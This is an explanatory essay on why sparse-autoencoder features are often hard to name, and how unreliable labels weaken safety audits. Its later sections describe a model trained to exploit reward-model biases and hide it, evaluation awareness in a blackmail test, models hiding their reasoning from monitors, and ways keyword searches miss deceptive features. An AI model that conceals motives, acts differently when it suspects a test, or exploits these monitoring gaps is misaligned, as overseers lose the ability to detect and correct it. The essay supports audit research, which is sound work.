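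One of these pairs affects how widely the model spreads probability across possible next tokens. This spread is measured by entropy, which is the H statistic with tokens in place of names. The pair's examples show no obvious pattern, and the tokens it promotes are mostly meaningless. But its direction lies partly among those that have almost no direct effect on which token comes next, and earlier research had linked such directions to entropy. Removing the pair lowered the entropy, which is consistent with that research. The effect shrank when the researchers froze the step that rescales activations, which suggests that the pair works through that step. Some similar features had little effect on entropy, so this explanation doesn't cover all of them.

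The phrase "how uncertain the next token is" describes this pair fairly well, but an annotator who read only its examples would probably have called it noise.

Liu and Deng looked for another role that examples don't show. Their test for features that promote a coherent group of tokens leaves out about three quarters of the features in two Gemma models. Some features may instead affect attention, the process by which a model draws on earlier tokens as it processes the current one. Each attention head, one of several units that do this in parallel, compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier token. Multiplying feature i's direction by the head's query weights gives a vector qᵢ, and multiplying feature j's direction by its key weights gives kⱼ. Their match is

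s = (qᵢ · kⱼ)/√d

where d is the length of the two vectors. If s is high, a token on which feature i is active will tend to attend to tokens on which feature j is active.

Liu and Deng converted these scores into shares of attention and looked for two kinds of specialist. "Query specialists" give more than 95% of their attention to just ten other features. "Key hubs" receive an average of more than 25% of the attention of the ten features that attend to them most. They then switched specialists off and measured the change in attention. Because removing almost any direction changes something, they compared each specialist with a non-specialist that was active at the same point in the text and whose direction had the same length. Removing the specialist changed attention more in 93% to 100% of pairs for query specialists and 88% to 98% for key hubs.

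These tests used only the passage on which each feature was most active, so they don't show how much a feature matters in ordinary text. A feature that fails the token test may still have a name. For example, a feature for sarcasm would probably fail because sarcastic sentences share no particular words. The figure of three quarters also depends on cutoffs that Liu and Deng set at the median of one layer.

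### Whether features come back

Researchers can also train several SAEs on the same data, changing only the random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired the features of two such SAEs one to one. They counted a pair as shared if the two features' directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. For an SAE with about 33,000 features on the small model Pythia 160M, 42% were shared. For one with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, only 30% were. Even when they compared nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the others. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE offers one useful way of dividing up activations rather than a complete list of the features a model "truly" uses.

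In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. These figures look better than Paulo and Belrose's, probably in part because the SAEs were smaller and only the decoder directions had to match. Longer training helped up to a point, but about 8% of features were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

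Unstable features also contributed less to the model's performance. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random sets of stable and unstable features, using four times as many unstable ones because they are active less often. Switching off the stable features still harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much more.

A feature that reflects something real can still fail to reappear in a second SAE. Suppose a model stores a pattern as a plane, and one SAE covers that plane with three arrows at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, while another uses arrows at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Both SAEs have found the same plane, but each arrow is 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart, a cosine of 0.5, so none of the arrows count as shared.

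Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The unstable features of each SAE were concentrated in a limited region of the activation space that stayed much the same from run to run. They also built artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but the features they learned for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the mechanism can produce unstable features, though it may not explain all of them.

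Languages divide the same range of colors differently. Zuni, for example, has a single category for yellow and orange. Similarly, if an SAE divides a plane arbitrarily, its individual features may be hard to name even though the whole plane is simple to describe.

### The case that nameless features are artifacts

A skeptic could argue that a feature nobody can describe is probably an artifact of the SAE. SAE training favors sums of few features, which sometimes divides things in a strange way. For example, an SAE may have one feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". Training penalizes using both on "lion" more than using one, so the general feature may stay off there. Its accurate label is then "words that start with L, except 'lion'", as with the feature for words beginning with "sta" that ignored "state". With enough exceptions, SAE training would produce a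 feature that no short label fits.

Some evidence supports the skeptic. Paulo and Belrose found that features shared by more SAEs had labels that scored higher on average. In GPT-2, perfect label scores were 4.5 times as common among stable features as among unstable ones. A feature without a good label is therefore more likely than most to depend on the starting point of training.

But many features don't fit this pattern. One of Paulo and Belrose's unshared features had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with its closest match in the other SAE, yet its label, "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", scored 0.865 on detection. The unstable features in GPT-2 were also fairly understandable. Their labels often described fragments of words, and 39% of them included the term "substring", compared with 11% for stable features. Labels for stable features more often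 described phrases, grammatical roles and broader groups of meanings.

Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the features were stable, but their labels could still score well, as Heap and colleagues had found for other random networks. The quality of a label therefore doesn't show whether a feature is real or an artifact.

Finding a feature again in other runs does not prove that it is real, because all the runs use the same method and data, and a flaw such as the missing "lion" could recur every time. Stability also depends on the type of sparse autoencoder (SAE). With an older design, 81% of features were stable and 0.3% were unstable, but the SAE explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for the newer one.

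Researchers have reason to be more suspicious of features they can't label, but not to discard them without testing them. The best evidence that such a feature is real is that it has an effect researchers predicted in advance, and that this effect is larger than a matched comparison feature's. Many features have not yet passed or failed such a test. Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense features they studied.

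### Four kinds of namelessness

*Differential Ineffability and the Senses* (Levinson and Majid, 2014) defines ineffability as the degree to which something is hard to put into language. Treating it as a matter of degree is useful for features too, because "nameless" can describe four different situations.

| What people can do | Example | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Describe it in a phrase, though no single word exists | "The next word starts with R" | Readers use the phrase to pick out the feature from close alternatives |
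| Give a true description that fits too many things | "Punctuation marks" | Readers accept the description but can't find the feature with it |
| Learn it from examples without being able to state it | Sexing chicks, by reputation | People sort new examples correctly, but their descriptions don't help others |
| Neither learn nor state it | AlphaGo's 37th move, so far | People do no better than chance even after long training |

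A missing word is the easiest problem to solve. In the last layer they studied, Sun and colleagues found 114 features that promote or suppress tokens with a particular first letter. For one of them, 98 of the 100 tokens it affected most started with R. English has no single word for this property, but the phrase "starts with R" is enough. As with other output features, the harder part is knowing to look at the feature's effects.

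"Punctuation marks", one of the labels in Paulo and Belrose's examples, scored 0.49 on detection. That is no better than chance, probably because nearly every passage contains punctuation. As with "pink" and "legal text", a more specific description of the feature may exist.

Other features seem to change their meaning from one text to the next. Sun and colleagues studied a pair of opposite features that separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. They strengthened one of the two features while the model wrote, then asked a second model which feature's examples the result resembled. The second model's answer was inconclusive in 4% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 71% when they came from other texts.

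Such a feature may work like the word "here", which has a consistent use but refers to a different place each time. Its label would have to describe a role, such as "the topic now under discussion", rather than a subject. Sun and colleagues can't rule out that the pair has a single abstract meaning that nobody has recognized.

### Skills that seem impossible to explain

The philosopher Diana Raffman, in *Language, Music, and Mind* (1993), gives one reason people can perceive more than they can name. Listeners can hear a slight difference in pitch between two notes played one after the other, but they can't remember it well enough to tell later which of the two notes they are hearing. Names for the notes would therefore be of little use to them. By analogy, annotators may notice a difference between two sets of passages side by side but be unable to recognize it in a new passage.

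Experts can also fail to explain something that turns out to have a simple description. People long thought that telling male from female chicks on the day they hatch took years of practice and was nearly impossible to explain. In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987), Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar asked people with no experience to sex chicks from photographs, and they did only slightly better than chance. After brief instructions on where to look and which shape to look for, they judged the photographs again and did about as well as a group of experts.

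The test used photographs, so it didn't teach people to handle live chicks or to judge hundreds an hour. But the instruction described a distinction that had seemed impossible to put into words. Features that annotators recognize but can't describe, like some of the vision features that people could locate in images, may also become describable once someone works out what the annotators are responding to.

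### Learning categories with and without names

People can learn a category even when they have no good names for the things that define it, but it takes them longer. Zettersten and Lupyan (2020) showed this in *Finding categories through words*, which reports seven experiments with 465 people. In the first, participants sorted three-colored circles into two categories and learned after each answer whether they were right. One color always indicated the right category, and the other two did so 75% of the time.

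Half of the participants saw colors that are easy to name, such as blue and orange, and the rest saw colors like a murky mustard, for which fewer than 10% of people give the most common name. The rule was equally simple in both conditions.

To choose the colors, Zettersten and Lupyan used Simpson's diversity index:

D = Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / (N(N − 1))

N is the number of answers, and nᵢ is the number that used name i. D is the probability that two answers drawn at random are the same. If six people say "red" and four say "pink", D is (30 + 12)/90, or 0.47. If the other four each give a different name, D is 0.33, although percent agreement is 60% in both cases.

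The table shows the average percentage of correct answers. Guessing would give 50% in most of the experiments, but 25% in 2A and 2B, which had four categories.

| Experiment | Materials | Easy to name | Hard to name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Colors | 84.0 | 67.7 |
| 1B | Same colors, different pair to learn | 82.7 | 75.0 |
| 2A | Same colors, each person learned both sets | 76.3 | 61.9 |
| 2B | New colors, matched more closely | 77.6 | 65.5 |
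| 3A | Random polygons | 85.9 | 68.3 |
| 3B | Polygons that are equally easy to tell apart | 81.5 | 66.3 |
| 4 | Shapes made of triangles, upright or rotated | 72.2 | 64.4 |

People learned more accurately with easily named materials in every experiment, and they also improved faster. Easily named colors might also be easier to tell apart, so Zettersten and Lupyan timed other people as they judged whether two colors were the same. The difference in learning remained in experiment 2B, which used sets with almost identical scores on this test.

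Experiment 4 used the same shapes in both conditions, upright in one and rotated in the other. One shape looks like a duck when upright, and 36% of people called it that. When it was rotated, the most common answer was a high heel, given by only 9%. The advantage for easily named shapes was smaller here, and it was no longer statistically significant among people who had learned the categories well by the end. Rotation also makes a shape harder to recognize as anything, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of having a name from the effect of having a meaning. Studies of verbal interference, like those with colors, are more direct evidence that words help, because doing a verbal task at the same time makes people worse at learning categories that are easy to put into words.

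Zettersten and Lupyan suggest that names help people form hypotheses. "It's the red ones" is easier to think of and to test than a guess about a color somewhere between pink and purple. If the same is true of annotators, they will overlook patterns more often when the parts have no short names. Some features that experts have dismissed as noise may be of this kind, though nobody has tested this.

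The results for hard-to-name colors are also encouraging. In the first two experiments, 34 of the 50 people tested on these colors got at least six of the last eight answers right, after 16 earlier trials. About one in seven would score that well by guessing.

Researchers could use the same procedure for features, showing people one passage at a time, asking whether it activates the feature, and then telling them the answer. People who can then classify new passages correctly, including close distractors, have learned something about the feature, even if they can't describe it. If they fail, the feature may still be learnable with more practice, or by people who know more about the subject.

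### Teaching chess concepts by example

AlphaZero learned to play chess far better than any human by playing against itself, without human supervision. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) developed a way to extract concepts from it that appear to go beyond what human players know. They taught these concepts to four top grandmasters using example positions, and all four became better at solving such positions.

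This is good evidence that people can learn unnamed concepts from a model. But a player who solves a position may not be able to state the concept behind it, so we can't tell from this study whether the concepts only lacked names or were also hard to describe. Four players are also too few to show how many others could learn the same concepts.

The players were also all world champions, as Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) note in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They argue that people can learn a new concept only if it lies just beyond what they already understand, which makes champions the best candidates to learn AlphaZero's ideas. Some ideas may lie further beyond what even champions understand. In 2016, the related program AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move in a game of Go against the champion Lee Sedol, and Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim write that nobody has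 yet worked out the general concept behind it.

### Coining new words

Some researchers propose inventing words for concepts that people and models don't share, because familiar names can mislead. For example, when researchers found a "sentiment neuron" in a language model, the name implied that the neuron tracked what people mean by sentiment. A new word would remind readers that the model's concept probably differs from theirs.

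Hewitt and colleagues answer four objections:

- *Larger models will come to share our concepts.* They reply that models with superhuman abilities will have more concepts that people lack.
- *We already have enough words.* They accept that a long description may always be possible, but it is awkward to use and hard to combine with other words, as "house" combines in "houseboat".
- *We need a complete map of the model's parts instead.* They doubt that this is practical for large models. Biologists have mapped every connection in a small worm's nervous system and still don't understand how it works.
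- *We should describe the mechanism exactly, without abstraction.* They reply that every description leaves something out, since nobody would describe a model atom by atom.

The answer to the second objection limits the value of a new word. If a long description is always possible, the word mainly saves time. It can't make clear a feature that nobody understands, because someone still has to teach people what the word means.

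One method teaches a model new words. Researchers add a word to the model's vocabulary and use it in requests such as "Give me a ___ answer", each paired with a preferred and a rejected response. Training adjusts only the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, so the model behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word.

One new word helped Google's Gemma model follow instructions about length. When asked for 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words, Gemma never complied on the test questions, but it often did when the new word replaced "ensure" in the request. Another new word made its answers more varied. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its chance of finding a randomly chosen number was only about 20% even after 100 guesses. Its guesses varied much more when the prompt included the new word.

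Both words express ideas that people already have names for, so these experiments don't test whether coining a word helps with a nameless feature. Hewitt and colleagues came closer with a third word, which they trained on answers that Gemma itself had rated highly or poorly. Answers requested as "extremely" good in this sense averaged 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not" good. The model had learned to use the word, but a person has to infer its meaning from the answers.

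### Asking a model what its new word means

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tried asking the model. They taught a small Gemma model seven words, each from examples of one kind of answer, such as short or flattering ones. They then asked it for synonyms and longer descriptions of each word. To check these, they put the description in place of the word and measured how much of the effect remained:

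share of effect = (x − base)/(examples − base)

Here x is the score with the description, "base" is the model's normal score, and "examples" is the score of the answers it learned from. A share above 100% means the effect was stronger than in those answers.

| Kind of answer | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
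| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusing | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |

The long descriptions mostly worked well, but a stronger model had written them from the small model's answers to twelve questions. The main exception was the word for frequent use of "like". Single synonyms did much worse, and many resembled the existing word whose embedding the researchers had used as a starting point. For example, the word for short answers started from "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact" and "precise". The word for frequent use of "like" started from "single", and its synonyms included "lone" and "solitary". The synonyms probably reflected what remained of the old word's meaning as well as what the model had learned.

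This check is a communication task with a model as the listener, so a description can pass it without making sense to people. In an earlier, informal test, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that meant one-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the effect in the examples. The word also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model, whose median response fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words "machine-only synonyms". A feature label of this kind could score well and still mislead people, as could the private conventions that an NLA's two models could share.

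New words can also express a concept that ordinary speakers have no use for. The researchers trained one to mean "more probable according to a stronger Gemini model", along with words for short answers and answers with many numbers. Gemma produced a more probable answer 67% of the time when prompted with the word, and 28% of the time when given five examples instead. Using all three words together gave a combined score of 0.48, compared with 0.39 using examples, so the words kept some of their meaning in combination.

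None of these experiments tested whether a coined word helps people. Zettersten and Lupyan cite earlier studies in which participants learned hard-to-describe categories much better when given made-up names for them. Researchers could try this with a feature that has passed the label-free tests. Two groups would learn the feature from the same passages, but only one would get a name for it. Both groups would then sort new passages, including close distractors. If the named group did better, coining words would be worth the effort. If its members also agreed on which new passages the word fits, and the feature was active on those passages, they could use the word with one another even if none could define it.

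## What oversight loses when it relies on labels

Auditors who check a new model for dangerous behavior have long transcripts, a dictionary of many thousands of features and limited time before release. They can rarely study examples to learn what a feature does, so they use labels to decide where to look. If a feature's label is poor, they may never run the experiments that would show what the feature does.

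### How auditors use labels

The simplest method is a keyword search. An auditor looks for features with a word such as "deception" in their labels, then checks where in the transcripts those features are active. Software can do part of this. According to a third-party summary, *Section 4b*, software used in the audit of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview picked out SAE features for concepts such as deception, distress and reward hacking (gaming the way a task is graded), then used them to monitor samples of the model's training transcripts.

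Auditors can also start from a suspicious episode and read the labels of the features active in it. Hundreds of features may be active in a short passage, so auditors need a way to rank them. A companion summary, *White-Box Interpretability*, explains that the Mythos Preview auditors used gradients to estimate which features had influenced the model's behavior. Auditors can instead skip features and read text generated from the activations, as with an NLA.

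In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested several of these methods on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that they had given a hidden motive. They first trained it on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of four teams discovered the motive, and the fourth could only prompt the model and read its answers. In a later comparison of eight methods, analyzing SAE features and searching the training data worked best. But *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights March 25* points out that keyword searches required auditors to know what to look for.

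### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists SAE features, activation oracles and attribution graphs among the tools used in the model's safety audit. An attribution graph estimates how much each active feature contributed to a particular output. The auditors also used NLAs, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later described what the auditors found with them.

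In one test, auditors gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem to solve with a code tool. The answer was 491, but they had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Some NLA explanations referred to deception, and an auditor who searched for that word might have concluded that the model had planned to deceive the user. But the references appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers thought it had noticed the discrepancy, not planned a deception. An attribution graph supported the rest of their account. The model had worked out the answer before using the tool, and a feature for numbers ending in 91 outweighed one for numbers ending in 92.

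A keyword search also helped researchers investigate why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language, such as Russian. They searched the explanations of five transcripts for language names. The language of the eventual answer came up long before the model started using it, while other languages hardly came up. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples that paired a prompt translated into English with an answer still in the original language.

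The most important finding concerned awareness of being tested, because safety tests are informative only if a model behaves in them as it would in real use. In one test, Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which gives it a chance to blackmail him. In one transcript, it chose not to blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. Yet an NLA explanation included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

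In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took transcripts from 16 evaluations and generated explanations at 50 random tokens in each. A language model judged whether each explanation referred to a test, and a transcript counted as "aware" if at least one did. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the tested model never said that it suspected a test. The rate of aware transcripts was 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, and under 1% in real conversations on Anthropic's chat service.

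Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers checked whether the measured rate changed when it should. They took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt that mentioned testing and on a similar prompt that did not. Adding this difference to the activations while the model was running, a technique called steering, raised the rate on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate. Rewriting prompts from eleven evaluations to look like real requests lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all of them, though several of the changes were small enough to be noise.

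These checks make it likely that the explanations reflect something real, but what their words mean is less clear. The grader counted "a complex GPQA-style question" as a sign of awareness (GPQA is a science test). A model could represent that a question looks like one from GPQA without representing that someone is testing it. Rewriting the prompt also removes the resemblance, so it can't show which of the two the model represents. The steering result is better evidence because the prompts stayed the same.

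The percentages are also hard to interpret. If the grader wrongly flagged one explanation in a thousand, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware by mistake, because each has 50 chances to be flagged. The method can also miss awareness, and on the blackmail test it found less than the model had openly expressed. If signs of suspicion appear at 1% of a transcript's tokens, 50 random tokens will miss them all about 60% of the time. Sampling was not the only problem, since even explanations of tokens next to the model's open statements did not mention a test.

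Anthropic also tested whether the model's awareness of being tested affected its behavior. Steering against this awareness led to "modest increases" in some misaligned behavior, mainly cooperating with harmful instructions and misuse, according to the system card as quoted in the commentary *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*. The ordinary tests may therefore have made the model look slightly safer than it is. Alternatively, suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognizes misuse, in which case it would have the same protection in real use.

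The sources disagree about whether steering reduced unspoken awareness. The commentary concludes that steering mostly reduced open mentions of testing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that open mentions and unspoken awareness both fell on three of the nine evaluations they reanalyzed. On the other six, both were close to zero even without steering. The sources may disagree because they measured unspoken awareness differently.

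### How a search can miss the relevant feature

A search can't return a feature that has no label or a concept that the SAE never learned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an AI agent the task of finding the Haiku model's hidden motive. Their SAE, trained on generic text, revealed features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for exploiting reward models. Agents with an NLA found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data, while agents without one found it in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools.

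A label can also be too broad. A feature that is active when a model hides a mistake in a program might be labeled "computer code". A search for "deception" would miss it, and a search for "code" would return it along with hundreds of others.

Even a good label may not contain the word an auditor searches for. *White-Box Interpretability* gives eight examples of feature labels from the Mythos Preview audit, including "avoiding suspicion", "strategic manipulation" and "theft rationalization". None of the eight contains "deception", so a keyword search for that word would miss them. A search by meaning would probably find "avoiding suspicion", but it wouldn't help when the label is wrong.

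Wrong labels do more damage when they sound convincing, because auditors have no reason to look further. Suppose a feature's strongest examples all come from novels in which characters lie, and its label is "fictional dialogue". Someone auditing a customer-service model would probably skip it. Conversely, a feature labeled "deception" may respond to news reports about fraud but stay inactive when the model itself deceives someone.

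An example with invented numbers shows how these losses combine. Suppose 40 of the 16,384 features in a dictionary are active when a model conceals something from its user, and an auditor searches the labels for "deception".

| Condition | Share that meets it | Features left |
|---|---|---|
| Active during concealment | – | 40 |
| Has a label | 80% | 32 |
| Label is specific enough | 75% | 24 |
| Label is correct | 75% | 18 |
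| Label contains "deception" | 33% | 6 |

The search finds 6 of the 40 features, or 15%. If the labels of 24 unrelated features also contain "deception", only a fifth of the 30 results are relevant. Adding synonyms might raise the number of relevant features found to 15. But no search terms can reliably find more than 18, because the other 22 have missing, vague or wrong labels.

Auditors may need only one relevant feature to notice a problem. Suppose three of the 40, chosen at random, are active in a certain episode. The chance that the first search found none of them is

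(34 × 33 × 32)/(40 × 39 × 38) ≈ 0.61

For the search with synonyms, it is

(25 × 24 × 23)/(40 × 39 × 38) ≈ 0.23

A search can therefore catch most episodes even if it finds less than half of the relevant features, provided the labels fail independently. But features that are active together are often similar, so their labels may fail for the same reason. If all three are always found or missed together, the search with synonyms misses 25 in 40 episodes, or about 63%.

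Finding nothing is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Suppose the auditor starts with a 20% suspicion that the episode involves concealment, and at least one of the features from the first search would be active in 10% of innocent episodes. If none is active, the probability of concealment falls only to

(0.2 × 0.61)/(0.2 × 0.61 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 14%

### What a label does to its reader

Once auditors find a feature, its label may affect how they see the examples. In a 1932 experiment, Leonard Carmichael, H. P. Hogan and A. A. Walter showed people 12 ambiguous figures and told them what each one resembled. For example, one group heard that two circles joined by a line looked like eyeglasses, and another heard that they looked like a dumbbell. When people later drew the figures from memory, many drawings had shifted toward the named object. About three quarters of the drawings that had changed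 most resembled it.

N. G. Hanawalt and I. H. Demarest found in 1939 that names distorted people's drawings even when people first heard them at recall. This suggests that people use a name to fill in what they have forgotten, even if the name did not affect what they originally saw.

Describing something can also make it harder to recognize, an effect called verbal overshadowing. In 1990 Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery. Those who then described the robber's face were 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a lineup than those who did an unrelated task. In 2014 Alogna and a large group of colleagues repeated the experiment in many laboratories and found that the effect was real but depended heavily on timing. The difference was 4 points when people wrote the description right after the video, and 16 points when they wrote it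 20 minutes later, shortly before the lineup. Because the robber was in every lineup, these experiments can't rule out that the describers became more cautious about choosing anyone, rather than worse at remembering him.

The 1932 experiment is closer to an auditor's situation, because auditors usually read labels that someone else wrote. An auditor who has read the label "deception" may later remember a passage about planning a surprise party as more sinister than it was. Verbal overshadowing is more relevant to annotators who write a label and then judge new passages from memory. But neither line of research involved model features, and auditors can reopen the examples, unlike the witnesses, who couldn't watch the video again. Zettersten and Lupyan also found that names can help people learn a category, so hiding labels completely could do more harm than good.

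Researchers could test whether a feature's label affects how people predict what activates it. They could show several groups the same ambiguous passages, with the label "deception", the label "keeping surprises" or no label, and ask which new passages would activate the feature. If the groups chose different passages, the label would be affecting their judgment. Researchers could then repeat the test with the original passages in view to see whether this is enough to correct the bias.

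### Whether rough labels are good enough

Defenders of labels can reply that a search only has to narrow the options, because auditors check the results. In the invented example, one in five search results is relevant, compared with one in 410 features in the whole dictionary. Anthropic likewise treats NLA explanations as leads to confirm by other methods.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) provides more evidence for this view. Shone and Dunlap used automatic descriptions, top examples and readouts of each neuron's effects to choose neurons that might detect harmful text. These neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity searches of the text itself, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Because the selection also used the examples and readouts, the result doesn't show how much the descriptions helped.

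This reply is convincing about false alarms but not about misses. An auditor who strengthens a "deception" feature may discover that it only makes the model write crime stories, but nobody runs that experiment on a feature the search didn't return. To estimate how much auditors miss, researchers have to plant a problem and see whether auditors find it. In the Haiku experiment, even agents with an NLA but no training data failed at least 85% of the time. That test was artificial, and a real audit would use more methods and attempts, but a single failed search can't rule out a hidden motive.

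In the same experiment, the agents' success depended heavily on their search terms and where they looked. When agents could search only the data from the first stage of training, they often tried "reward model" and found the fictional study almost immediately. Agents that could also search the later training data did worse because they expected the problem to be there and spent most of their time searching there.

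Auditors may soon have to rely more on a model's internals. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explains that Anthropic's team had shifted toward work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that models' written reasoning may reveal less in future. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to a Chinese-language article about the update, 新浪网's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), Anthropic uses methods that inspect activations to catch problems that other monitoring misses, but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main defense. Labels suit that role because finding a worrying feature can justify an investigation, though finding none proves little.

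### Safeguards

Every label could come with a describability score that shows who used the label, what they had to tell the feature apart from, and how often they succeeded. For example, an auditor who saw "model scorer, ten nearest features, 62%" would know that the label often fits a neighboring feature. Search tools should not hide features with low scores, because auditors would then miss the features that labels describe worst. It would be better to set these aside to study with other methods.

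If annotators can answer "no adequate label", the tool should show how much of an episode such features account for. One simple measure is

coverage = activity of features with adequate labels / activity of all features

If the features active in an episode have a total activity of 50, and those with adequate labels account for 30, coverage is 60%. An auditor who found nothing would know that the other 40% of the activity came from features without adequate labels. But activity is only a rough guide to importance, since a weakly active feature can still change what the model does.

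Keeping examples next to each label would help auditors notice when the label is wrong. The examples should include weak activations and passages that activate similar features. Auditors could also read the examples and write down what they think the feature represents before seeing the label. This takes longer, so it may be practical only for features that would affect a decision.

Some methods, such as trained probes, don't need labels. A probe can detect information that a description leaves out, as in Denamganaï's experiment with hints. But someone has to decide what the probe should detect and collect examples of it. If all the examples of deception come from role-play, the probe may learn to recognize role-play instead.

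Comparing two versions of a model requires less guessing in advance. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) describe how OpenAI researchers studied a model that had become misaligned after extra training. The researchers first selected the SAE features whose activity had changed most, a step that doesn't depend on the features' labels. Shone and Dunlap similarly compared individual neurons before and after training, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviors. These comparisons need an earlier version of the model, and they can miss a problem that both versions share. Someone still has to work out what the selected features do.

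Causal tests can show that a feature or direction matters even if nobody can name it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, uses as its main example of useful work Anthropic's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress its awareness of being tested. Steering, like switching a feature off, needs a matched comparison, such as a random direction of the same strength. Even then, the result may have more than one explanation, as it did for Opus 4.6.

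Auditors can estimate what a search missed by checking a random sample of the features it did not return. Lawyers use a similar check when searching large collections of documents. Suppose 2,000 such features are active in an episode, and auditors examine 200 of them closely. If they find three that are relevant, they would estimate that the search missed about 30. If they find none, there could still be up to about 30, because a sample of 200 would miss all 30 about 4% of the time. The sample also can't reveal features whose relevance the auditors fail to recognize, so they should test some of the unclear ones by switching them off.
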